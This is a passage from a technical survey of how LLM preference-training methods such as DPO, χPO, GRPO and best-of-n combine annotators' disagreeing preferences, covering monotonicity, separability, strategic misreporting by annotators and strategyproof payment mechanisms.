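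χPO changes one line of DPO. In place of the logarithm of x = π(y)/π_ref(y), its loss uses x + log x, and it clips very large gaps. The term x comes from a chi-squared penalty and log x from a KL penalty. The method needs both because the chi-squared penalty alone can give a response zero probability, and the policy then no longer reveals what the response's reward was. Even a small KL term prevents this.

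An example with four responses illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response probability ½, two rare responses 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and the fourth response the rest. The safe response is worth ½ and the fourth is worth 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fit can then choose the wrong one as the best.

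If it does, DPO with τ = 0.05 gives that worthless response 96% of the probability. With the same τ and mistaken reward, χPO gives that response 0.5% and the safe response 99%. A larger τ would protect DPO from the mistake but keep it too close to the reference policy, which often gives the worthless fourth response. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no value of τ solves both problems for DPO.

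The general guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π\*. Define the coverage of π\* as

$$C(\pi^*)=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

averaged over prompts. It is 1 for the reference policy and large for a policy that relies on rare responses. In the example, it is 2 for always giving the safe response and 2,000 for always giving one of the rare ones. With a suitable τ, the expected reward of χPO falls short of that of π\* by an amount of order √(C(π\*)/n), leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. The corresponding result for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, including policies that nobody would want.

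This guarantee is informative about rates, but its numerical values aren't usable because it contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if rewards span a range of 5. It also assumes that one true Bradley-Terry reward generates the comparisons, that developers sample the compared responses from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the optimum. When people disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model can't describe, χPO ranks responses by Borda score, given unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, because it still uses a logistic loss. Huang and colleagues also prove that a guarantee of this strength is impossible when the goal is a Nash equilibrium under general preferences, though an iterated version of χPO achieves a weaker one. *SquareχPO* (2025) uses least-squares regression to adapt the method to settings where developers must protect the privacy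 of the data.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) later compared DPO and χPO with its own method, PEPO, which trains an ensemble. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply for every model tested. PEPO avoided the drop and consistently beat χPO, though by less when the responses came from the reference policy itself, which is the case the χPO theorem covers. The theorem gives no guarantee to the many developers who train on public datasets of other models' answers.

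### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, as *LRHP* (2024) explains, the model writes n candidate responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. If the rewards contain no ties, the probability of returning y is

$$F(y)^n-\big(F(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^n,$$

where F(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives y or a response with a lower reward. The first term is the chance that no candidate is better than y, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse.

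This formula depends only on the order of the rewards. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, best-of-n with n = 2 returns A 33% of the time, B 56% and C 11%. With n = 10, it returns B 98% of the time. DPO and IPO rewards have different gaps but the same Borda order, so with exact fits they would produce the same best-of-n policy. The infinite rewards that unanimous votes can produce also cause no problem. However, best-of-n ignores the size of a majority. If two responses are equally likely and n = 2, it returns the more popular one 75% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it.

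With n candidates, the chance that a response appears among them is at most n times its original probability, so an error in the reward model can't raise the probability that the method returns a rare response by more than a factor of n. With n = 10, this is close to the limit of 11 for the chi-squared penalty in the earlier example.

### How GRPO pools preferences

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rescales the rewards before it uses them. For each prompt, it samples a group of G responses from the current policy and converts each reward into an advantage,

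$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and d is the standard deviation of its rewards. GRPO then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages, subject to a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this process comes to rest. They ignore the clipping that limits the size of each update, which doesn't matter once the policy has stopped changing.

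The usual description of GRPO's penalty as an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) is misleading. The estimate has the right value when the current policy supplies the samples, but its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), and training follows the gradient. If a(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from the policy, the resting point satisfies

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-a(y)/\tau}.$$

Standard training would have an exponential here, which would make the policy a weighted geometric mean (a logarithmic pool) of the reference policy and the distribution implied by the rewards. GRPO pools them differently because it uses a different penalty and because a(y) comes from normalised rewards.

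The normalisation has the larger effect on divided populations. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, 51% of people prefer the first, and a reward model fitted to those preferences scores it 0.04 higher. At τ = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library that Vojnovic and Yun cite, standard training gives the first response a probability of 73%. GRPO gives it 98% with groups of two and over 99.9% with very large groups. The GRPO figures would be the same for a 99% majority, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The effective penalty also weakens as the policy settles on one answer, because rewards vary less within each group.

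With groups of two, GRPO's advantage is 1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other, so the procedure resembles NLHF. The response it favours then depends on whether a reward model or a person judges each pair. In the running example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.04, the Bradley-Terry rewards always rank B first, and GRPO gives B a probability of 97%. If a randomly chosen person judged each pair instead, a(y) would be y's average margin against the policy, and the resting point would be 77% for A, 18% for B and 4% for C. The results differ for the same algorithm and population because a fitted reward model combines people's preferences before GRPO starts, whereas with fresh votes GRPO combines them during training.

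Vojnovic and Yun also consider two changes to GRPO. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the influence of the reward gaps, and correcting the penalty's gradient restores the exponential. With both changes, GRPO combines preferences in the same way as standard training. If only the penalty's gradient is corrected, the resting point may not be unique when groups are large and the penalty is strong.

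### Experimental comparisons

Tang and colleagues compared the losses in their family on a summarisation task, with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergences. The losses needed different KL weights to reach their peaks, about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most others. When a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries instead, the losses again performed about equally well if each had a suitable weight.

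One reason to be cautious about these weights is that a direct method's penalty acts only on responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that, near the reference policy, the loss penalises the squared difference in log ratios between the two compared responses. The gradient of the true KL penalty has the same form as this penalty's gradient, but averages over the policy's own responses.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) found that DPO was very sensitive to the KL weight. In one set of runs, DPO's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% with a weight of 0.01, but reached 51% with a weight of 0.05. The paper proposes an alternative, MMPO, and reports each method's best win rate against its starting model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.

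| Starting model | MMPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 68% | 16% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 67% | 51% |

DPO did slightly better on the middle model and far worse on the smallest, which ended training well below its starting point. Because the difference changes direction between two models of the same family, it probably reflects stability and tuning more than which loss represents people better. The models are also tiny by current standards, and language models did the judging.

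A win rate is also the wrong measure for some of the effects described above, because two policies can have the same win rate even if one of them has dropped every minority response. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) comes closer to a suitable test. It compares DPO with variants that use other f-divergences, including chi-squared, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and measures the diversity of the answers as well as their quality. But diverse answers can still represent the wrong mixture of opinions, so a test of aggregation would have to compare them with the votes of the people who disagreed.

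## How the policy responds when the answers change

Suppose one more annotator compares y with z and picks y. Monotonicity requires training to favour y at least as much as it would have without that vote. Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several versions, which measure y's lead over z in reward, y's own reward, or the probability the policy assigns to y. Some versions compare the minimum of the loss with and without the vote, and others compare the model before and after a single gradient step, a small parameter adjustment that lowers the loss. A local guarantee covers a vote of very small weight, and a global one covers any number of votes.

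### Preferred answers that become less likely

Bareilles and colleagues ran DPO on six Llama models, the base and instruction-tuned versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At each gradient step, they recorded how the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The base models tended to behave better than the instruction-tuned ones, though not reliably.

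Likelihood displacement occurs when training makes preferred responses less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image-text models, where the chosen response's implied reward rose briefly and then declined. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 HH-RLHF pairs.

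| Passes through the data | Average log-probability, preferred | Average log-probability, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247 | −259 | 12 |
| 100 | −281 | −335 | 54 |
| 1,000 | −308 | −437 | 129 |

A thousand passes is far more than a developer would normally use, but the preferred responses had already become less likely after a hundred. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that the DPO loss can fall even when the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses drop, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator has judged.

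Monotonicity compares the policy trained with a vote to the policy trained without it, so a response's probability can fall during training without violating monotonicity. In the running example, C wins 45% of its comparisons with A, yet exact training at τ = 1 rightly lowers C's probability from 33% to 12%. This explanation is less plausible for the fall in the GPT-2 run, where each preferred response had presumably won its only comparison.

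### Why the lead still grows

Bareilles and colleagues prove that y's lead over z does move in the right direction, at least locally. Let θ\* be a minimum of the loss on the existing data, H the matrix of second derivatives there, and g = r(y) − r(z) the lead. Adding a vote for y with small weight ε adds εℓ(g) to the loss. At the new minimum, the pull of the new vote balances the pull of the old data, which is approximately H(θ − θ\*). Solving for θ gives

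$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*\approx-\varepsilon\,\ell'(g)\,H^{-1}\nabla g,\qquad g(\theta_\varepsilon)-g(\theta^*)\approx-\varepsilon\,\ell'(g)\,\nabla g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla g .$$

The theorem assumes that H is positive definite, so the last product is positive unless ∇g is zero. The DPO loss always falls as the lead grows, so ℓ′ is negative and the lead increases. The argument does not assume that the model is linear.

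If training finds the exact global minimum, adding a vote of any weight can't raise that vote's own loss term. The old minimum already has the lowest possible loss on the old data, so if the new minimum had a higher loss on the new vote, its total loss would be higher than the old minimum's. In DPO, this means the preferred response's lead over the rejected one can't shrink.

Both arguments require a loss that keeps falling as the lead grows, but the IPO loss pulls every lead towards a fixed target, even from above. Suppose the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over C, and τ = 0.5, which makes the target 1. In the fitted policy, A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. Adding a vote for A over C reduces that lead to 4/3, and with a uniform reference policy A's probability falls from 67% to 56%. This failure occurs only when someone adds a comparison. If an annotator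 changes an existing answer from z to y, the loss changes by −4g, which always pushes the lead up.

The hinge loss is flat once the lead exceeds 1, so a further vote has no effect there. It also has a kink at 1, so the second derivative used in the proof doesn't exist at that point.

### Votes that backfire

The same calculation shows why y's own reward can fall. Define c(u, v) = ∇r(u)ᵀH⁻¹∇r(v), which measures how strongly evidence about v carries over to u. The vote changes r(y) by approximately

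$$-\varepsilon\,\ell'(g)\,\big[c(y,y)-c(y,z)\big].$$

A vote for y over z lowers y's reward if evidence about z affects y's reward more than evidence about y does. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with a linear reward and two features. Responses Q, S and T have features (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). A vote for Q over S is evidence that less of the first feature is better, so the weight on that feature falls, and Q's reward falls with it. With a Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, one such vote moves the rewards from zero to −0.40 for Q and −0.80 for S, while T stays at 0. A policy proportional to exp(r) would then give Q 32% of the time instead of 33%, and T, which nobody has judged, 47%.

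The running example behaves the same way when the reward model's only feature is length, with values 0, 1 and 0.9 for A, B and C. A vote for C over B lowers the weight on length, which reduces C's reward but not A's, so A gains relative to C.

Giving every response its own reward guarantees monotonicity. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models that generalise are monotone too. Their condition applies to the matrix of inner products between the responses' feature vectors. When any positive multiple of the identity is added to this matrix, the inverse of the result must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They compare a vote to a heat pump working between two responses. The heat spreads to similar responses, but none of them warms up more than the preferred response. The condition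 holds, for example, when each response belongs to one category and its reward is a category score plus an individual correction.

Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that language models satisfy the corresponding condition, because it covers every pair of possible responses. The condition is sufficient, so its failure alone doesn't prove that votes backfire, but the experiments show that they sometimes do. For a single gradient step on one comparison, y's reward rises if ∇r(y) has a positive inner product with ∇r(y) − ∇r(z). When two responses share most of their wording, their gradients are nearly equal, and the inner product could easily be positive or negative. This fits earlier findings, cited in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), that link displacement to pairs of similar responses.

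### What maximum likelihood guarantees

The guarantees are much stronger when every response has its own reward. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) study maximum-likelihood fits of the Bradley-Terry model and related models, such as Thurstone-Mosteller, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that adding votes for y over z raises y's reward and lowers z's, each relative to every other response. In the idealised version of standard training, the policy's probability of y therefore rises and its probability of z falls.

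The proof for three responses fixes y's reward at zero. More votes for y over z lower z's reward. The best reward for the third response depends on z's reward but not directly on the votes between y and z. It moves in the same direction as z's reward, so it also falls, and y gains relative to both.

They also prove a form of unanimity. The fit doesn't rank y below z if y beats z more often than it loses to z, and also has more wins and fewer losses than z against every other response. If it did, swapping their two rewards would raise the likelihood. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail once rewards share features.

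Monotonicity helps explain why the Bradley-Terry fit can contradict majorities. Suppose A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and C has beaten B once. As votes for B over C accumulate, B's reward must rise relative to A's, and B overtakes A once it has more than four wins over C. To estimate how often such conflicts arise, Noothigattu and colleagues drew three win rates uniformly at random from those where every pairwise majority agrees with a single ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit disagreed with that ranking in 16.6% of cases. The Borda theorem gives exactly one in six. Real win rates aren't uniformly distributed, so the figure shows only that such conflicts don't require unusual data.

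### Merging datasets

Developers often pool comparisons from several sources. Separability requires that if the fits to two datasets both rank y above z, the fit to the combined data does too. The Kemeny rule satisfies a weaker version, which applies only when the two datasets produce the same whole ranking.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood violates separability. In their example, A beats C by 6 votes to 4 in both datasets. In the first, C also beats B by 100 votes to 1, and in the second, B also beats A by 100 votes to 1. A Bradley-Terry fit to either dataset alone puts A ahead of C by log 1.5, or 0.41. The combined data contain both 100-to-1 results, so the fit puts C ahead of A by 3.9. They consider this outcome perfectly sensible, and it is hard to disagree, because neither dataset alone contains the chain of comparisons that places C above A.

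Whether Bradley-Terry violates separability depends on which pairs each dataset compares. If both datasets compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by Borda score. The combined score is a weighted average of the two separate scores, so a response that ranks above another in both datasets also does so in the merged one. But a developer who merges public datasets that cover different pairs can change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same. Thurstone-Mosteller can violate separability even with equal numbers of comparisons, and did so in about 1.5% of simulated dataset pairs with three responses.

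### Gaining by misreporting

Monotonicity guarantees that an honest answer helps the response the annotator chose, but it doesn't make honesty the annotator's best strategy. In the running example, the majority can put A ahead of B by claiming to prefer C to B.

The next table shows the policy from a Bradley-Terry fit with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1. It uses the earlier utilities for a minority with strong feelings.

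| Who claims to prefer C to B | A | B | C | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The majority | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Both groups | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The majority gains by lying, but average utility falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The minority can then limit its losses by telling the same lie, because it prefers C to A. If both groups lie, the policy nearly always gives C, although everyone prefers B to C.

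At τ = 1, the majority's lie lowers its own utility from 0.60 to 0.52. The lie raises A's probability from 33% to 38%, but it also raises C's from 12% to 33%. Whether lying helps the majority depends on τ, which annotators normally don't know.

### What strategyproofness costs

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this requirement is restrictive for rules that accept any ranking from each of finitely many voters and return a single winner. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three alternatives can win, one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

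Gibbard extended the result to lotteries, where gaining means getting a higher expected utility. A strategyproof rule must then be a random choice among unilateral rules, where only one person's ranking affects the outcome, and duple rules, where only two fixed alternatives can win. If the rule must also choose a response that everyone ranks first whenever there is one, only random dictatorship remains, in which each person has a fixed probability of having their top choice selected as the outcome. Weaker goals are still possible, such as the limit on manipulation that Kim and colleagues prove for their proportional method.

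Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the cost in welfare. With k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable average utility. Suppose a dictator slightly prefers one response to another, while the other k − 1 people get almost nothing from the first and value the second highly. The method returns the first response and loses nearly everything. (For random policies, their proof uses dictators where Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule, but the bound survives if the example gives each person many near-favourites.)

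The worst-case loss is much larger than the loss in the running example. When the minority in that example feels strongly, random dictatorship achieves an average utility of 0.63, compared with 0.725 for the best policy, so strategyproofness reduces average utility by about 13%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without strategyproofness, a single strategic labeler can make a method that maximises summed rewards almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one response has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The labeler pretends to care enormously about that feature, and the method picks the response, which is nearly worthless to everyone else. MaxMin-RLHF can also be manipulated. Suppose response y has features (½, ½), z has (¾, 0), and two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (½, ½). Both labelers get ½ from y, but the second gets only ⅜ from z, so the method chooses y.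 If the first labeler claims weights of (1, −1), y appears to give that labeler nothing, and the method switches to z, which actually gives them ¾.

### Medians and separate votes

The impossibility theorems allow people to have any preferences, and assumptions that restrict those preferences can make better rules possible. Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, fits a linear reward to each labeler's answers and takes the median weight on each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible medians. A labeler who wants more weight on a feature than the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, and pretending to want less can only lower it.

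With exact weights, this method is strategyproof if the average features that policies can achieve fill a box, so that each feature can be set independently of the others. When the weights are estimated from n comparisons per labeler, with d features, a labeler can still gain from lying because of estimation error. This gain is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The welfare shortfall is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors.

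These conditions are restrictive. For example, one prompt with three responses and two features produces a triangle of achievable averages, not a box. The number of comparisons per labeler also has to grow faster than the square of the number of labelers. With 10 features and 100 labelers, each labeler would need to make about a million comparisons, ignoring constants, for the second term to be as small as the first.

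The welfare bound also needs the median weight on each feature to approach the average as more people join, a condition the theorem omits. In the earlier example of a chatbot that mentions a grant, users gain on average but the median user loses, so the method would never mention the grant, however many people took part. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far people are from the middle, but the average gain depends on those distances.

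Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that a deployed model faces a series of choices between two options and that each person's utility adds up across those choices. They prove that taking a separate majority vote on each choice is then strategyproof. Voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win, and a vote on one choice doesn't affect the others. Because votes record only which option a person prefers, nobody can gain by exaggerating, but strong preferences also count no more than weak ones. The approach doesn't directly cover prompts with three or more responses, where majority votes between pairs of responses could form a cycle.

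Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof rules in general. Each person must face a menu of model behaviours that depends only on other people's reports, and the rule must deliver that person's favourite item. This is hard to achieve because a single model has to be everyone's favourite from their own menu. Finding a full list of strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem.

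### Charging for influence

With payments, a provider can maximise total welfare without giving people a reason to lie. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share a fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

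Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying about its rewards. If its rewards are all above zero and not all equal, it can always gain by understating the reward of its least favourite response, even if it knows nothing about the other groups.

The remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays for the harm it does to the others, measured by how much lower their total reward minus the penalty is than it would be under a model trained without the group. A group's reward minus its payment then equals the provider's whole objective minus an amount the group can't influence, so if the group reports honestly, the provider maximises exactly what the group wants.

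In the running example, suppose there is no penalty and each group's total utility is its average utility times its population share. If the minority feels strongly, honest reports lead to B. The majority gets 0.275 from B instead of 0.55 from A, so the minority pays the difference, 0.275, for an outcome worth 0.45 to it. The majority pays nothing, because the minority would also have had B without the majority. If the minority's feelings are mild, B is worth only 0.135 to it, but pretending to feel strongly would still cost 0.275, so the payment reveals the strength of preference that rankings leave out.

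Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, using one reward model for each of two simulated groups. In one test, the first group valued harmless answers and the second valued humorous ones. Either group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Once the payments were included, honest reporting was the best strategy in every setting tested.

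Computing the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group. Stopping those runs early saves compute and keeps honesty optimal, but some payments may become negative. Reusing checkpoints from the main run requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee. The payment also requires an objective that adds up across groups, which rules out Nash welfare and MaxMin-RLHF. A more basic objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as strength of feeling. That may be tolerable among departments of one company, but payments would be a poor way to decide what a public chatbot says about politics.

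Paying annotators raises different problems because nobody can check an opinion against the facts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which can reward honest subjective answers without an immediately observable ground truth. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a mechanism for labelers who report probabilities instead of choices.

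When the truth emerges later, payments are not needed to make honesty optimal. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study workers who judge claims about, for example, traffic. The platform later checks the claims and gives more weight to workers who were right. They prove that honesty is then optimal and that the total loss from not knowing the best worker in advance grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, whereas under a median rule it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. These results do not apply to matters of taste, because no later check could show who was right.

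### Whether annotators would manipulate

Few annotators are in a position to act strategically, although An and Du assume they will once they understand the aggregation rule. In the running example, the majority can benefit from lying only if it knows roughly how the population divides, which responses developers will compare, and whether τ is low, and if enough of its members join in. The effect of any one answer is even harder to predict when the reward model generalises, and as the length-only example shows, even an honest vote can have the opposite of its intended effect.

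Some lies require much less knowledge. In the setting of Sun and colleagues, understating the value of a disliked answer works whatever the other participants report. Each member of a small panel has more influence, and a coordinated group can act as one large voter.

Contracted annotators may care more about pay than about how the model behaves. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. This shows a willingness to lie for money, but direct evidence of annotators lying to steer a model is hard to find. Ordinary users, who also supply comparisons, have more reason to care how the model behaves. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models of known quality and giving less weight to users who often prefer the weaker one. This should catch careless users, but it would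 also discount anyone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

Failures of monotonicity could encourage manipulation. Fageot and colleagues warn that users who see a response do worse after they vote for it may withdraw their data or start answering tactically.

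## Criteria for classifying the methods

Training methods that look alike can treat disagreement differently. In the running example, a Bradley-Terry fit to the raw votes ranks B first, while the same fit to majority labels ranks A first. Under ideal conditions, DPO produces the same policy as two-stage training, even though it has no reward model. The criteria below therefore sort methods by how they combine people's preferences, and each criterion separates two otherwise similar methods.

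### Information read from the population

In 1977 Peter Fishburn classified voting rules by the information they need. As *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) explains, a C1 rule needs only the direction of each pairwise majority, while a C2 rule also needs its size. All other rules are C3. The Copeland rule is C1, the Borda rule is C2, and random dictatorship is C3 because it depends on each person's favourite. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) also counts C1 rules as C2, which Fishburn did not.

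Majority labels and raw votes differ only on this criterion. Random dictatorship is not a C2 rule, because it gives different results for the two populations described earlier whose win rates are all 50%.

Ding and colleagues work out what a developer accepts by using only margins, here the number of people who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. If everyone gives a complete ranking, a rule depends only on margins exactly when it has two properties:

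- Preferential equality: if two people both rank y directly above z, swapping the two responses has the same effect on the result whichever person does it.
- Neutral reversal: adding two people with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

Instant runoff violates preferential equality. In one example, 3% of voters can change the winner by swapping two Republican candidates if those voters are Republicans, but not if they are Democrats. The Borda ranking and maximal lotteries satisfy both preferential equality and neutral reversal. Neutral reversal is more debatable, since opposite rankings from two people might be a reason to favour a compromise between them. Bradley-Terry violates it in the sizes of its reward gaps, because annotators with opposite rankings pull every win rate towards 50%.

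Even complete rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so Fishburn's classification needs another class for methods that use response times, payments or graded answers. This class separates the response-time estimator of Echenique and colleagues from random dictatorship. In the running example, random dictatorship returns the same lottery whether the minority feels strongly or mildly, while the estimator could distinguish the two cases.

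### Stage, target and output

The stage at which a method combines people's preferences can change the result even if the algorithm stays the same. In the running example, GRPO with groups of two favours B when a fitted reward model scores the responses, but favours A when a randomly chosen person judges each pair.

Methods that use the same information can also have different targets. NLHF and the proportional method of Kim and colleagues both use only win rates, but NLHF targets an equilibrium, while the proportional method approximates the shares of first choices. Other targets are a collective ranking, as in the Copeland rule, and a measure of welfare, such as average or minimum utility. A target may require more information than the method uses. First-choice shares are C3 information and can't be determined from win rates alone, so Kim and colleagues can guarantee each response only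 a fraction of its share.

A method may output one response, a lottery, or a separate policy for each group. This criterion separates GLHF from the same algorithm run with everyone in one group. In the coffee study, the algorithm lost most of its advantage when run that way.

### Reference policy and sampled pairs

Developers' choice of which responses to compare affects a Bradley-Terry fit but not an accurate preference model, so NLHF without a penalty still chooses A no matter how often C appears in the data.

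Methods that use a reference policy differ in how they use it. For two responses, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends on the votes and τ. GRPO's factor also depends on the reference policy. Vojnovic and Yun derive a formula for GRPO with groups of two. If τ = 1 and one response always gets the higher reward, its final probability is the square root of its probability under the reference policy. Its odds rise 11-fold if it goes from 1% to 10%, threefold if it goes from 25% to 50%, and about twofold if it goes from 81% to 90%.

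### The model that a guarantee covers

A property may hold for the ideal optimum, for a restricted class of models, or for a trained network. The majority-based loss of Xiao and colleagues and the Copeland-based rule in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* both respect unanimity when every response has a separate reward, but only the Copeland-based rule does when rewards and voters are linear.

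Halpern and colleagues add that a good property of the reward needn't carry over to the policy, which also depends on the reference policy.

### A single objective for all methods

Raheja and Pochhi classify methods by preference model, type of regularisation, and whether the data are stored or freshly sampled. They also claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, GRPO and ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning) are all special cases of one objective. This objective applies a convex function to the difference between two responses' values of τ log(π/π_ref) and averages the result over recorded comparisons. Their theorem supports this claim only for DPO and IPO, though it also covers sequence likelihood calibration.

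GRPO is not a special case of their objective. Under that objective, the votes on a single pair determine the best gap, so training multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the reference policy. GRPO's factor ranged from about 2 to 11 in the example above. GRPO is not a special case of the original ΨPO objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues either, because that objective also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

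KTO fails for a different reason. Its result in the running example depends on the threshold people use to separate good responses from bad ones, but an objective that uses only comparisons must give the same result for any threshold. Raheja and Pochhi's own formula for KTO averages over good and bad responses separately and contains no pairs.

SimPO fits if all responses have the same length and the reference policy is uniform. ORPO doesn't, because its fine-tuning term depends on the probability of the chosen response itself, not just on a gap.

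The three axes aren't much help with aggregation, because DPO on raw votes and DPO on majority labels have the same position on all three. They are useful for other purposes, such as predicting when a method will suffer from missing data.

### Matching losses with voting rules

An and Du come closer to what is needed here, with a table that gives each loss a voting rule and a list of axioms. Some of its entries are hard to defend. The table credits every objective that depends only on majority directions with unanimity and Condorcet consistency, but a rule that ranks responses by how many majority contests they *lose* also depends only on majority directions. For linear rewards, no such rule can guarantee unanimity. The table also treats DPO as a "tournament solution" with variable properties and lists the Bradley-Terry loss as Borda-like, although the two maximise the same likelihood in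 the ideal case. (The DPO formula in the table leaves out the reference policy, which makes it a different method.)

Two of the table's losses come from An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, who designed them to imitate the Kemeny and Copeland rules while remaining trainable by gradient descent. Let t be the reward gap r(y) − r(z), and let v be 1 if the annotator chose y and −1 if they chose z. The losses are

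$$\ell_{\text{Kemeny}}=\sigma(-vt/T),\qquad \ell_{\text{Copeland}}=-v\,s(t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2,$$

where T is a temperature and s is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The Kemeny loss is close to 1 when the reward clearly disagrees with the annotator and close to 0 when it clearly agrees. As T shrinks, the loss becomes a count of disagreements, and An and colleagues prove that its minimisers approach the best ranking the model can produce by Kemeny's standard.

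The Copeland loss does not implement the Copeland rule. Averaged over the population, its first term for a pair is −(2P − 1)s(t), where P is the share who prefer y. If the developer removes the penalty and sharpens s into a step, minimising the total loss means agreeing with majorities, weighted by their margins. This is Kemeny's objective again, whereas the Copeland rule gives every majority the same weight. The limit theorem in *Differential Voting* does not show that training with this loss follows the Copeland rule, because it holds the reward fixed and counts how many responses that reward places below a given one, without identifying the reward that training would choose.

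The 23-voter cycle from the first section shows the difference. The Copeland rule declares a three-way tie, while Kemeny reverses the narrowest majority and ranks B over C over A. The ranking from the "Copeland" loss depends on its penalty. With a strong penalty, the gaps stay small, the loss is nearly quadratic, and the ranking follows Borda, which elects C. As the penalty weakens, the ranking approaches Kemeny's, which puts B first.

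An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five to nine alternatives, with one free reward per alternative. They report that the Bradley-Terry fit stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when a single set of utilities generated the preferences. This is odd, because the Borda and Kemeny rankings are the same if responses with higher utility do better against every opponent and all pairs are compared equally often. The gap presumably comes from how the experiment trained or scored the models, so it is weak evidence about the loss.

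### Classifying the properties themselves

Dai and Fleisig adapt voting axioms to reward models, which must score unseen responses on behalf of unseen people. Their unanimity axiom adapts well to this setting. If every person values y above z by more than a margin ε, the reward model must also score y above z by more than ε, even if nobody has compared the two.

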